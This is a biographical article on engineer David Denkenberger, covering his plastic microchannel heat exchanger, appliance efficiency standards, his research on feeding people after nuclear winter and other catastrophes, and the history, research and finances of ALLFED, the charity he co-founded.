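# David Denkenberger, engineer and co-founder of ALLFED

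## Who is David Denkenberger, and what has he done as an engineer?

David Denkenberger is an energy engineer at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. People outside engineering mostly know him for claiming that humanity could keep eating even if smoke or dust blocked the sun for years. As an engineer, he works on heat exchangers and the energy use of buildings and appliances, and he had done so for some years before he began studying catastrophes.

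Four terms recur in his later work. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or seriously harm a large share of humanity. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and estimates to decide where money and work do the most good. Denkenberger has published many of his arguments on its online forum. Resilient foods are foods that people can produce at scale when normal farming fails, such as sugar made from wood or seaweed grown on ropes. He used to call them "alternate" or "alternative" foods.

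### Training

Denkenberger's homepage lists a bachelor's degree in engineering science from Pennsylvania State University (2002), a master's in mechanical and aerospace engineering from Princeton (2005) and a doctorate in civil engineering from the University of Colorado Boulder (2010). According to his HuffPost contributor biography, *Dr. David Denkenberger*, he won a Barry Goldwater Scholarship and a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship and is a registered professional engineer.

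*Expanded microchannel heat exchanger* (Denkenberger, Brandemuehl and colleagues, 2012) cites Denkenberger's doctoral dissertation under civil engineering, as does his homepage, while *David Denkenberger*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks staff biography, says he earned the doctorate in the Building Systems Program. The two names don't conflict, since civil engineering was most likely the degree and Building Systems a programme within it. This is an inference from how the University of Colorado Boulder is organised. It keeps civil, environmental and architectural engineering in a single department, where two of his co-authors on the heat exchanger paper worked, and its catalogue still places doctoral work on building energy there.

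### The heat exchanger

Denkenberger began listing his inventions in sixth grade and had more than a thousand by 2018, he told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Many turned out to be impossible, impractical or already invented by someone else. He considered the heat exchanger from his doctorate the most promising.

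Denkenberger's engineering work started with the problem of dirty water. In places with no water treatment, a simple solar cooker can kill the germs by heating water to about 65 °C, without boiling it. But the heat then leaves with the treated water. A heat exchanger uses the outgoing hot water to warm the incoming cold water without mixing them, so treating the same amount of water takes far less solar heat. Poor households need the device to be very cheap, and plastic can withstand 65 °C, so Denkenberger looked for a way to build one out of plastic.

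Refrigerators, cars and power plants contain heat exchangers, in which two fluids run along opposite sides of a wall and heat crosses from the hotter one to the colder one. Engineers rate an exchanger by its effectiveness, the heat it transfers as a fraction of the most it could transfer. In an example from Denkenberger's US patent, *Microchannel expanded heat exchanger* (2017), one stream enters at 70 °C, and the other enters at 30 °C and leaves at 65 °C. The cold stream gains 35 of a possible 40 degrees, so the effectiveness is 87.5%, compared with 60 to 80% for ordinary exchangers.

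Getting above that range takes much more wall area. For two equal streams flowing in opposite directions, effectiveness is NTU/(1 + NTU), where NTU, the "number of transfer units", is the wall's ability to pass heat divided by the heat capacity of the flow. An effectiveness of 70% needs an NTU of about 2.3, while 90% needs an NTU of 9, or almost four times the wall area for the same flow.

Narrow channels make a heat exchanger's wall cheaper because heat travels only a short way through the fluid and the wall can be thinner. Denkenberger and colleagues calculated the saving in their 2012 paper. If the wall stays at a tenth of the channel's width, the material needed per square metre and the resistance to heat both shrink in proportion to the width. Material cost per unit of heat-transfer ability therefore falls with the square of the width, so halving the width cuts the cost to a quarter.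 Thin walls also make plastic usable. It conducts heat some 500 times worse than a typical metal, but that hardly matters when the wall is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

Making such channels is the expensive part. Manufacturers etch or machine them, or build them up by lithography, and all of these methods cost a lot. There is a plumbing problem as well, because the tiny channels have to line up with the manifold, the part that splits the flow from one pipe among them. Denkenberger's idea was to make the whole thing flat and open it up afterwards:

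1. Lay one thin sheet on another and weld them together along a pattern of lines.
2. Add a third sheet and weld it to the second one only, in a different pattern.
3. Keep adding sheets, alternating the two patterns.
4. Pump air between the sheets, so that the unwelded strips swell into channels, and fix the block in a frame.

The same welds form the manifold at the ends of the sheets, so the core and manifold are already aligned and only the ordinary pipe connections remain to be made.

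Denkenberger needed to weld two plastic sheets together without also welding a third. He first tried shining a laser through clear plastic onto a black metal plate, so that heat would rise from the plate into the plastic. He flew to Chicago with a set of clear samples, but none of them worked. By then he had used up his free time on the laser, so he says he paid the operator $200 an hour to drive to Walmart for garbage bags. Black plastic absorbs the beam at its surface, and the heat spreads downwards. He had already done some calculations on opaque material, so it wasn't pure luck that the bags worked. The laser stayed on each point for a fiftieth of a second, long enough for heat to travel about 0.04 mm down. Each bag layer was 0.028 mm thick, so the heat passed through the first layer and into the second without reaching the third.

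The prototype worked, but its best measured effectiveness, water to water, was 72%, about the same as an ordinary exchanger. The team's model had predicted as much as 94%. The channels were roughly 2 mm across, and the 2012 paper defines a microchannel as one under 1 mm, so the test never reached the scale where the savings become large. The case for the design at this stage was its low cost, which the prototype could not demonstrate because a laser traced every weld at $200 an hour.

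Denkenberger and his co-authors spent years investigating why the heat exchanger was less effective than expected. Denkenberger, Brandemuehl and colleagues (2018), in *Expanded microchannel heat exchanger*, scanned the prototype with X-rays and found that the channels varied in height, so water ran quickly through some and barely moved through others. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Expanded Microchannel Heat Exchanger*, used those measurements to model every channel, and their model matched the experiments with a typical error of 3.8%. Two of the seven columns of channels for each fluid were nearly shut. Heat loss to the room caused much of the remaining shortfall, and they estimate that the effectiveness would have exceeded 80% without it.

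One plausible fix is to put three such units in a row, which the 2012 team calculated would reach 90%. The material is so cheap that three units might be affordable. Denkenberger, Parisi and Pearce also built a second prototype, closer to a product, to recover heat from the air that a vehicle's ventilation expels. In *Towards low-cost microchannel heat exchangers* (2014), they reported measuring about 70% at the highest air flow. (Joshua Pearce, an engineer, also wrote the 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* with Denkenberger.) For the original purpose, Denkenberger and Pearce modelled a whole solar pasteuriser in *Design Optimization of Polymer Heat Exchanger for Automated Household-Scale Solar Water Pasteurizer*, and estimated that it would cost one fiftieth as much as one with a coil of copper tube. Their estimate assumes a low price for the plastic exchanger, which would require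 making it in a factory.

By 2018, the project had stalled at the manufacturing stage. Denkenberger's plan is a roll-to-roll production line that adds sheets continuously and laser-welds each one through a patterned mask. The line would cut the cost per unit but needs upfront investment, and he told Wiblin and Harris that he still needed a near-term use to justify it. Printing glue between the sheets might replace the laser.

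He applied for a provisional patent in December 2009 and a full one a year later, and the US patent office granted the full patent on 11 April 2017. It covers the method of manufacture and belongs to Denkenberger Thermal, a company. In 2012 his consulting firm held a licence from the University of Colorado. By 2018 he owned the patent himself and had licensed it to Academic Technology Ventures, a firm that commercialises university inventions and was then talking to manufacturers. He had made several prototypes by then, but nobody was mass-producing the device. He still lists it among his research subjects.

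### Appliance standards

Denkenberger's efficiency work has reached far more homes than his invention. He spent five years as a consultant at Ecos (later renamed Ecova) in Durango, Colorado, probably from about 2010 to 2015, counting back from his later jobs. His team, Research and Policy, looked for appliances that other efficiency experts had ignored.

The team worked on external power supplies, the small boxes that turn mains current into the direct current a computer needs. Each one uses little energy, and they come with so many products that regulating them looked hopeless. The team wrote an efficiency test, then took units apart to learn why some were more efficient and how much more those cost. It argued to the California Energy Commission that one rule could cover every power supply, whatever product it powered. California set a standard, and the US Department of Energy more or less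 adopted it nationwide. Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that the project cost less than $1 million over quite a few years and saved $1 billion worth of energy. He also said that it was "a little before my time", so the credit belongs mainly to earlier colleagues.

In a second interview he gave a figure ten times as large. That figure is for a different standard, on battery chargers, which he did work on, as he told Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*. Many chargers for nickel batteries had no circuit to switch them off, so they kept feeding current into a full battery indefinitely. With some chargers, the battery returned 2% of the energy that went in. Laptops already had the cut-off because their lithium-ion batteries cannot take endless charging, and the team proposed using the same technology in everything from power tools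 to golf carts.

A federal standard stops states from setting their own, and the federal government was about to issue a weak one, so Ecos, with money from the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, helped California get its rule in first. Denkenberger dates the rule to about 2011 and says it took effect in about 2012. The team then persuaded federal officials to wait and see how California's rule worked, while the industry, unusually, pressed them to act quickly. A few years later, the federal standard broadly matched California's. Denkenberger estimates that the energy saved was worth around $10 billion.

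Both savings figures come from Denkenberger's own account in conversation, and both count the value of the energy saved without subtracting the cost of better hardware. Both also try to allow for what would have happened anyway. For power supplies, the analysis credits the team only with bringing the standard forward by a few years. For chargers, he counts seven years of savings because the Department of Energy reviews its standards that often and could have caught the problem at the next review. If the department would have acted sooner, the $10 billion figure is too high, though even a much smaller saving would justify a few consultants' time. He gives no cost for the charger project, so a ratio of savings to spending is available only for the power supplies, at least $1,000 of energy for each dollar spent.

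Denkenberger therefore recommends looking for products that nobody regulates, though some neglected products, such as foot massagers, use too little energy to be worth improving. He spent much of his own time on clothes dryers. Europeans were already selling dryers with heat pumps, which use much less electricity but cost more and dry more slowly, so he concentrated on adding a heat exchanger that uses the warm exhaust to preheat the incoming air. In 2021 he was still pointing out that the United States had no federal standard for commercial clothes dryers.

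### University posts

He moved from Durango to Tennessee State University in Nashville, where he taught architectural engineering for three years as an assistant professor. This was probably from about 2015 to 2018, since he was at the University of Alaska Fairbanks by December 2018. There he was an assistant professor of mechanical engineering and a researcher at the Alaska Center for Energy and Power. The university lists his expertise as heat exchangers, very small nuclear reactors and the organic Rankine cycle, a way of generating electricity with a working fluid other than steam. He also did laboratory work on food, and in 2018 he and his collaborators had just begun grinding up tree leaves to see whether people could safely eat the result.

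He was still living in Fairbanks in November 2021 but had moved to New Zealand by 2023. The *Mech Connect Annual Report 2023* (2023), from the University of Canterbury's mechanical engineering department, lists him as an associate professor. *Mech Connect* (2025), the most recent official listing, gives the same rank and also lists him as Director of Studies for fourth-year engineering. He remains an affiliate researcher at the University of Alaska.

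At Canterbury he teaches building energy efficiency and continues his energy research, but his doctoral students study how to cope with catastrophes. One is working on how to produce plant-based resilient foods, another on how to scale up industrial equipment, and a third on how society could withstand a "super pandemic".

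## How did he come to work on global catastrophes?

Denkenberger was looking for ways to do good with his money and research well before he thought about catastrophes. He told Wiblin and Harris that he learned in high school that $50 could pay for a year of elementary education in Haiti. He decided to live without many luxuries, give a lot of money away and do research that would help people. At Princeton he overlapped with Peter Singer, the philosopher who argues that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, and Denkenberger gave a sermon on the subject at his Unitarian Universalist church. He began working on animal welfare in about 2007, and by 2010 he had come to see existential risk as important. All of this comes from his own account.

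Many people reach that last view by counting everyone who might live over the next million years. Denkenberger had some training in economics, and many economists discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as one today, and a benefit a thousand years away counts for almost nothing. His two other reasons were that reducing the risk could be worth the money for people alive today, and that he thought people might build enormous numbers of conscious computers within about a century.

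In *My Cause Selection*, an essay for the effective altruism forum, Denkenberger explained why discounting doesn't remove the second reason. An efficient computer mind would need much less energy than a human, and it wouldn't take very long to surround the sun with satellites carrying thin solar cells and processors. If there were thousands of times as many such minds as there are people now, dividing by twenty would hardly matter. The argument assumes that conscious computers are possible and that their lives would be good. When a reader asked about their lives, he replied that they could be much happier or much less happy than humans, and that he was optimistic overall. By 2018, he was describing the long-term impact as his main motive.

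### Eating without sunlight

In 2011 he read *Fungi and Sustainability*, a paper by Ron Spinosa about how mushrooms could have thrived on dead trees after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Spinosa added that if the worst happened, "fungi will rescue our planet again", a line that appears in Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*. Denkenberger wondered why people shouldn't just eat the mushrooms instead of going extinct. He then looked for other ways to turn dead plants, and even fossil fuels, into food.

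The idea that fungi flourished around that time has some recent support. In May 2026, researchers reported evidence of fungal blooms both before and after the extinction, according to Live Science's *Did fungi give mammals an evolutionary edge after the dinosaur-killing asteroid hit?*. Denkenberger credits Carl Shulman, in *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012), with thinking along the same lines soon after he did.

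The obvious alternative is to store food. A year of dry food for one person fills a 40-gallon drum (about 150 litres), so feeding seven billion people for five years would take 35 billion drums. Denkenberger calculated that the stack would reach to the moon and back 40 times. At his figure of a pound of dry food per person per day, the drums would hold nearly six billion tonnes, more than two years of the world's grain harvest. He put the cost at many trillions of dollars. Buying the food quickly would also raise prices and kill millions of people through malnutrition, and buying it slowly would leave the world unprepared for years.

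This is a good argument against relying on storage alone. Storing a few extra months of food would cost far less and could help his plan, because new kinds of food take time to produce.

### The book with Joshua Pearce

Denkenberger developed the idea with Joshua Pearce, whom he had met as an undergraduate at Penn State. In *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with both men, Pearce said they took a very hard engineering class taught by Christopher Wronski. The two of them got As on one of the first tests, and everybody else failed. They started doing homework together and were still collaborating 18 years later. Pearce became a materials engineer and worked on cheap technology for poor communities. He recalls that Denkenberger wanted to treat feeding everyone after a catastrophe as an engineering problem rather than a social one.

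Their book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), covers eight catastrophes. A supervolcano, an asteroid or comet, or a nuclear winter could block the sun. Sudden climate change could ruin harvests without blocking the sun, and so could an unusually destructive weed, pest, bacterium or crop disease.

Denkenberger and Pearce worked out about ten ways to make food in these conditions. Most begin with something people can't digest, such as wood, leaves or natural gas. Mushrooms, insects, cows and sheep can all live on plant fibre, while rats and chickens could eat leaves that bacteria have partly broken down. People could also grind leaves, squeeze out the juice and boil it, which brings an edible protein to the top. The sea might even yield more fish if some light remained, because cooling surface water would sink and bring nutrients up from below.

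A factory could do this by turning plants into sugar, for example. Some biofuel refineries already make ethanol from stalks instead of grain. They use enzymes to break down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls, into sugars, which a fungus then ferments into ethanol. After a catastrophe, operators would stop before fermentation and draw off the sugar. They would have to purify it, since it may contain toxins, and give animals the types of sugar that people can't digest. Nautilus' *What to Eat After the Apocalypse* describes a variant in which bacteria release sugar as they digest wood, and rats or chickens eat the leftover pulp.

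Few such biofuel plants existed in 2018, so engineers would have to convert other chemical factories. As a precedent, Denkenberger cites American car makers, which switched very quickly to building aircraft and tanks during the Second World War. He hadn't yet worked out how feasible converting factories to make sugar would be.

Bacteria that live on natural gas were closer to commercial use. They get their energy and carbon from methane, the gas's main component, and need only a few added nutrients such as nitrogen. Companies had already built pilot plants to make fish food this way. The bacteria multiply quickly, so the speed of drilling for more gas limits how much food they can produce. Denkenberger estimated that gas production at the time could feed about half of humanity, but he expected it to supply a tenth of the world's calories at most.

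Growing crops under electric lamps, which people often suggest instead, would feed few people. A typical crop turns only about 0.3% of the light it receives into stored energy, and algae perhaps 3% in ideal conditions. Denkenberger said that even with the best algae, all the world's electricity would feed about 5% of people. In a 2018 discussion of *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* on the Bayesian Investor blog, one reader thought lighting 250 square miles of crops seemed doable, and another commenter pointed out that this would fall far short of the world's needs.

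Timing is the hardest part. The world has about six months of stored food just after the northern harvest, and perhaps two or three months at other times of year. Most of the new foods would take about a year to reach full production. Fast-growing mushrooms and leaf protein would have to fill the gap, and crop leaves alone may not be enough. Trees have far more leaves, but nobody knew whether an extract of maple or oak leaves was safe, which is why Denkenberger experimented with leaves in Alaska.

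Other foods have limits too. Cattle, sheep and goats supply about 5% of the world's calories and breed so slowly that he expected them to supply only 10% after five years. Living entirely on mushrooms would mean eating five kilograms a day, and growing enough of them indoors would take about a third of the world's building space. To meet the official US recommendations for vitamins and minerals, people would need a mixture of nearly all ten foods.

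Because any one food has weaknesses, Denkenberger proposes relying on several. When he later allowed for competition between them for raw materials and energy, he still found that the world could feed everyone two or three times over. That estimate is of what is technically possible, and it assumes that countries keep trading and sharing information and that most industry survives. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that most industry would survive, because a war between the United States and Russia might destroy about 20% of the world's total. The experts he had check individual foods generally told him that they had never considered the question but that it seemed possible, which is mild support for a plan that nobody has tried at scale.

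### How many nuclear weapons make sense?

The two men also worked on preventing one of these catastrophes. In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) asked how many weapons a country could use before the smoke seriously harmed its own people. They assumed that every weapon hit its target and that nobody fired back. Their main case was the United States, which is rich and has plenty of farmland, so any other nuclear power would fare worse.

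They adapted Denkenberger's model of nuclear winter and assumed that the amount of smoke is proportional to the square root of the number of weapons. A country with fewer weapons would aim them at the densest cities, so cutting the number by 90% removes much less than 90% of the smoke.

| Weapons the US uses abroad | Smoke compared with 7,000 weapons | Expected US deaths from starvation |
|---|---|---|
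| 7,000 | 100% | 5 million |
| 1,000 | about 40% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 12% | 0 |

They estimated that 100 weapons would kill at least 34 million people in China's largest cities, which they considered enough to deter anyone. They concluded that it isn't rational for any country to hold more than 100. Gizmodo calculated in *Morbid Researchers Imagine a Best-Case Scenario* that the limit would cut the world's nuclear weapons from just under 15,000 to 900 or fewer.

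The study makes a good case against having thousands of weapons but doesn't show that the limit should be exactly 100. Pearce and Denkenberger modelled nothing between 100 and 1,000. At 100, no Americans starve, and the harm comes from higher food prices, which would push about 5% of Americans into severe food insecurity. Six of the nine nuclear powers also couldn't feed themselves if trade and industry broke down. A small arsenal might tempt an enemy to destroy it in a first strike, so Pearce and Denkenberger would put the warheads on submarines or aircraft. They leave the effect on stability for later work.

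### What would preparation achieve?

By 2018, Denkenberger had quantified most parts of the problem. He thought a full-scale nuclear war would have about a 20% chance of causing global agriculture to collapse, meaning that today's crops could no longer grow where they grow now. He based this on estimates of which cities would burn, how much smoke would rise, how long it would block the sun and how crops would respond. His figure was lower than many analysts' because he allowed for attacks on missile sites or industry, which would burn fewer city centres.

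He and Wiblin disagreed more about how likely such a war was. Denkenberger's model used a very wide range of probabilities, with an average of almost 2% a year. Wiblin objected that this would imply a 72% chance of an all-out war over the previous 70 years. Denkenberger replied that it's wrong to compound the average, because a few very high values pull it up but can't push the chance of a war above 100%. Using the whole range, he calculated a 38% chance for the rest of the century, equivalent to about 0.6% a year. He accepted that one could argue for a half or a third of his original figure, but said this would barely change his conclusions.

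He also estimated how many people would survive if the sun were blocked, assuming that countries would keep trading food at a single world price but wouldn't let people migrate.

- About 10% would survive on stored food alone.
- About 30% would survive if countries learned of the alternative foods in time.
- Between 60% and 80% would survive if the world had done the research and made plans.

The 10% survival estimate assumes that food is shared unequally. If everyone got the same ration, the food would run out and nobody would survive. If food were sold at a world price, the richest could buy enough to live on. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Denkenberger said they would spend around $90 trillion on food. He also said that about 97% of people could afford to eat if factories could produce alternative foods for a dollar per dry pound. These estimates predate ALLFED's more detailed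 food-supply models, and the higher survival figures depend heavily on his judgement of how well people would cooperate.

The claim that changed his own life was about smaller disasters, which would cut world food production by about 10%, such as droughts and floods on several continents at once. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally*, estimated what it would cost to prepare for them. A British government study had put the chance of extreme weather on that scale at about 1% a year, rising to 80% over the century as the climate changes. There would still be enough food for everyone, but richer people would go on eating meat and bid up the price of grain, so hundreds of millions of poorer people could starve.

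They counted the benefit in expected lives saved, the number of lives a plan would save multiplied by the chance that anyone would need it. To see how the cost can be so low, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill 300 million people, and a $100 million plan would save a tenth of them. Over 20 years, the plan would save six million expected lives at about $17 each. Having it ready a day earlier would save about 800 more expected lives.

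Denkenberger and Pearce used wide ranges for each input and estimated a cost of $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved. They also estimated that each day of earlier readiness would save 100 to 40,000 expected lives. Charities that hand out mosquito nets spend thousands of dollars per life saved. Denkenberger presented the result to effective altruists in December 2016, in *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?*.

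He says he was pleased with the cost per life saved, but he acted because of the estimate that each day of delay would mean at least 100 fewer expected lives saved. He felt he had to donate immediately, and by 2018 he was giving half his income to ALLFED. He could do much of the research himself, but his donations paid for people with other skills, who could move the work along faster than he could alone.

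### Objections and his replies

Wiblin suspected that the cost estimates were too good to be true, because it would be surprising if one person could save huge numbers of others so cheaply. Denkenberger answered that inventors sometimes have effects on that scale. He also thought the cost was low because the field was neglected and nobody had yet taken the easiest and most useful steps. He conceded that cost-effectiveness estimates usually become less favorable as people study them, and that this might be especially true in a new field.

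Even $400 is roughly a tenth of the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, which leaves some room for error. But the range only covers uncertainty about the inputs that Denkenberger and Pearce chose. Nobody has been able to measure the most important input, how much a plan would improve survival, whereas the estimates for mosquito nets draw on field trials. It seems reasonable to accept that preparation could be very cost-effective without putting much trust in the figures.

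A listener to the podcast pointed out that Australia, New Zealand and Chile might cool much less than the north and could keep farming, so tens or hundreds of millions of people might survive without ALLFED's help. Denkenberger replied that smoke would spread around the world and that hungry people with ships might head for wherever food remained. He had also begun to think that some farming could continue near the equator. He expected conditions in the tropics during a nuclear winter to be fairly similar to those in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, where summers are too cold for trees but people grow potatoes.

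If he is right about the potatoes, people would be easier to feed in a nuclear winter, and the winter would be less likely to end civilisation for good. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched the subject, says in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that it's hard even to tell a story in which nuclear winter causes human extinction. Denkenberger was fairly optimistic that civilisation would recover from a collapse, but he worried that survivors would lack easily accessible fossil fuels and might trust strangers less. The case for his work based on saving lives is stronger than the one based on the distant future, because people in the worst-hit regions would need food even if others were safe.

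Another objection is that hundreds of millions of frightened people would think of these foods for themselves. Denkenberger agreed that some would, or would find ALLFED's work online. But some tasks take a fixed amount of time however many people work on them. A trial crop takes about three months to grow, and engineers need to test a pilot factory before they build a large one. He thought starting from nothing would take many months, and the world has only a few months of food. He also feared that leaders would choose war before they heard of an alternative, or would waste energy on a bad idea such as growing crops under lamps.

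This is a strong argument for doing experiments in advance. But publishing papers may not be enough, because somebody has to read them in time. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), Denkenberger and his team hoped the message would reach leaders through the media, through their contacts in the American, British and Indian governments, or by going viral. He guessed that their work so far had reduced the expected long-term damage from a catastrophe by only about 1%.

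Finally, a backup plan might make nuclear war seem less terrible. Reagan and Gorbachev both cited nuclear winter as a reason to cut their arsenals, and Denkenberger admits that a food plan could become an excuse to cut them more slowly. He considers this unlikely, and compares the objection to banning the tools that free people from crashed cars because they might encourage reckless driving. A food plan wouldn't protect anyone from blast and fire, and it would help after a volcanic eruption, which no treaty can prevent. If the plan halved the damage from a nuclear war, it would do harm overall only if it also more than doubled the chance of one.

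That reply is convincing about the decision to start a war but less so about arms reduction, where his own projects conflict. In the arsenal study, Pearce and Denkenberger argue that governments should give up weapons because using them would leave their own people hungry. But they also write that alternative foods could in theory prevent all starvation in the United States, which would remove much of that reason. Denkenberger made a separate argument for small arsenals in a comment on *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods than AI now?*, where he wrote that 100 weapons could kill as many people as died in the Second World War, and that this is enough to deter an enemy whether or not anyone has a food plan.

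## How did ALLFED begin, and how has it fared?

Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017, when no other organisation was working on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives that year and both names, and the year fits Denkenberger's (2025) mention of the group's "8 year existence" in an appeal for money. Some secondary accounts give 2012, which seems to be when he had the idea, since he had read the paper about fungi the year before.

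About nine people, many of them volunteers, worked for ALLFED in 2018, together doing the work of two or three full-time staff. Denkenberger led the group and donated to it. An early essay contest failed, and he called it ALLFED's biggest mistake.

ALLFED then grew with the help of one large backer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund had given ALLFED nearly $1.3 million by June 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum. That year ALLFED registered as a US charity in its own right and took on six research associates, four operations staff, five interns and 42 volunteers, according to *2022 ALLFED highlights* (2022). In 2025 the team was spread over 28 countries, and most members work part-time or unpaid.

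The charity's latest tax filing, for 2024, on ProPublica's *Allfed Institute* page, lists Denkenberger as president, secretary and treasurer. He takes no salary. According to the previous year's filing, reproduced by Intellispect, he worked 30 hours a week for ALLFED on top of his university job. Sonia Cassidy, the director of operations, sits on the board and was its only paid member, earning $149,839 in 2024. The other two directors were Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. As of November 2025, Juan García Martínez managed the research and Noah Wescombe ran the policy work.

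In small charities, one person often holds several offices, which leaves few people to check the founder's decisions. In 2025 ALLFED added an independent observer to its board, a voluntary post meant to make the board more transparent.

### From blocked sunlight to failed electricity

Denkenberger and Pearce's book was about catastrophes that stop crops from growing. People can also starve when sunlight is normal, if tractors have no fuel, factories make no fertiliser and nothing carries the harvest to the cities. ALLFED's *2025–2026 Organizational Strategy* therefore covers any event that removes at least 5% of the world's calories "or access to those calories".

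The second half of that definition covers infrastructure loss, the failure of electricity and industry over much of the world. A cyberattack could cause this, as could a nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere and sends out a pulse that wrecks electrical equipment over a wide area. An extreme pandemic could also cause it. If the people who run power stations are too ill or frightened to go to work, the electricity fails, and water pumps and food factories stop.

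ALLFED's answers to infrastructure loss are mostly simple machines. In a 2025 paper, Denkenberger and three colleagues show how to turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove for heating. Another paper examines running cars on wood gas, which wood gives off when heated with too little air to burn completely. The gas can fuel a petrol engine, which can then drive a generator. Grantable's *Allfed Institute* page lists a $25,100 grant in 2024 to convert a hybrid car so that it could chip its own wood and generate electricity.

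For pandemics, the aim is to keep essential workers healthy enough to do their jobs. One team studied cleaning workplace air with filters already made for other purposes, such as catching soot at coal plants. They found that some countries could make enough filters within a year. Because a fast-spreading disease would require protection sooner, they propose adding ultraviolet lamps or glycol vapours.

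### What would still grow?

In his early estimate that the world could feed everyone two or three times over, Denkenberger assumed that most industry would survive. ALLFED's later research makes that assumption less secure. Simon Blouin, Florian Jehn and Denkenberger modelled a war between the United States and Russia. According to a summary by Garcia and colleagues, the bombs would destroy only 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but global output could fall by 25% as surviving factories ran short of supplies from the destroyed ones.

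By November 2025, ALLFED's middle estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia was worse than that. It expected the war to disrupt between a third and a half of industry, which would cut crop yields by about 20% because farmers would lack inputs. Some 30 million tonnes of soot would cut yields by about 35% through cold and dim light. If the two losses multiply, roughly half of today's yields would be left. That need not cause mass starvation, since much of the harvest now goes to animals and fuel, but ALLFED also expects trade to break down widely, which would keep countries with a surplus from supplying others.

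Researchers often use 150 million tonnes of soot as the severe case for nuclear winter. A fairly cheap response to a severe nuclear winter is to change what farmers plant and where, since a field that has become too cold for maize may still grow potatoes. Blouin and colleagues tested this response with a crop model called MINK. In their simulations, moving cold-tolerant crops to suitable places roughly doubled the world's food production in the worst years.

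The team calls relocating crops a partial solution. How much it helps depends on how far production has fallen. If production were down to a fifth of normal, for example, doubling it would only bring it back to two fifths. Farmers would also need the right seed in the right country before the planting season, and many would be growing unfamiliar crops. Alexey Turchin and Denkenberger have started to address this inexperience by collecting northern farming methods, such as simple frost protection, that farmers in the tropics could copy.

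The rest of the diet would have to come from elsewhere. Michael Hinge and colleagues studied seaweed farming in the 150-million-tonne case and concluded that seaweed could play a critical role as food and as feed for livestock and farmed fish. Another study, of diets in poor countries, found that people would run short of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12 in particular. The researchers suggest fortifying food and adding seaweed and food made by microbes.

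Some of the new work covers problems that are easy to overlook when planning food supplies. In a severe nuclear winter, frost would reach deeper into the ground and could freeze up to nine million kilometres of urban water pipes. More than two billion people in 92 countries might lose their water supply. Piling soil over the pipes would prevent much of the damage, but millions of kilometres would still be at risk, and manufacturers could make only a fraction of the heating cable needed. Another study estimates how much food people could grow with animal-drawn ploughs in the hardest case, a nuclear winter in which industry has also failed.

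Nearly all the work on nuclear winter is modelling, which has to predict how crops would respond to conditions no farmer has recorded. Experiments could test some of those predictions. ALLFED estimates that a trial in growth chambers that imitate a nuclear winter would cost $100,000, and a larger crop-growing pilot $200,000 to $600,000. In November 2025 it listed both among the projects it would do with more money. I would put those trials ahead of another modelling paper, because a poor result for potatoes or seaweed would change the whole plan.

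ALLFED released sixteen papers in 2025, fifteen of them with Denkenberger as an author. By late November, journals had published four of the sixteen, and the other twelve were awaiting peer review. ALLFED staff also contributed to a review of research on existential and global catastrophic risk, which found that four of the field's ten most prolific authors have ties to the organisation. That is a lot of papers for a group this size, but the field is small, and the number of papers doesn't measure whether anyone uses them.

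### Advice to governments

In 2023 ALLFED began moving resources from research towards policy, and *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal* (2023) gives rising geopolitical tension as a reason. It had already briefed several NATO governments and UN agencies. That year it worked on proposals for Argentina, Australia and the United States on how to prepare for and respond to a food catastrophe. In 2024 it supported the British and Argentine governments and the Swedish presidency of the Nordic Council.

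ALLFED's contacts in 2025 ranged from first conversations with the Brazilian government to a round table with senior Australian officials. Its most concrete job was for Singapore's food agency, assessing how several kinds of global food failure could affect the country up to 2040, including the cost of its imports. The team compared the risks with past food shocks, made high and low projections, and estimated how likely a major disruption was.

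ALLFED also won a grant from Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, to campaign for a US rule that would automatically pause biofuel production if a global food shock struck, so that the crops would go to people instead. The idea is promising because it needs no new food technology. An automatic pause would also save the weeks that politicians might otherwise spend arguing with fuel producers while prices rose.

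All of this is advice, and in their review of 2025, Garcia and colleagues name no law, budget or emergency plan that a government changed because of ALLFED's work. Some influence may be hard to see, since officials rarely announce who persuaded them. One of ALLFED's goals for 2025 and 2026 was to collect feedback from policymakers and develop measures of its impact, which suggests that it didn't yet have good ones.

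### The money runs short

The tax filings on ProPublica show one very good year followed by a poor one.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $380,000 | $0 | $354,000 |
| 2023 | $2.53 million | $861,000 | $2.04 million |
| 2024 | $495,000 | $1.02 million | $1.76 million |

The zero for 2022 probably means that ALLFED's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handled its money in the early years, was still paying its bills. Most of the 2023 income came through two organisations. Grantable lists $1,586,000 from Founders Pledge and $721,066 from a community foundation in Boulder County, Colorado. Both pass on money from other donors, so the filings don't show who originally gave it.

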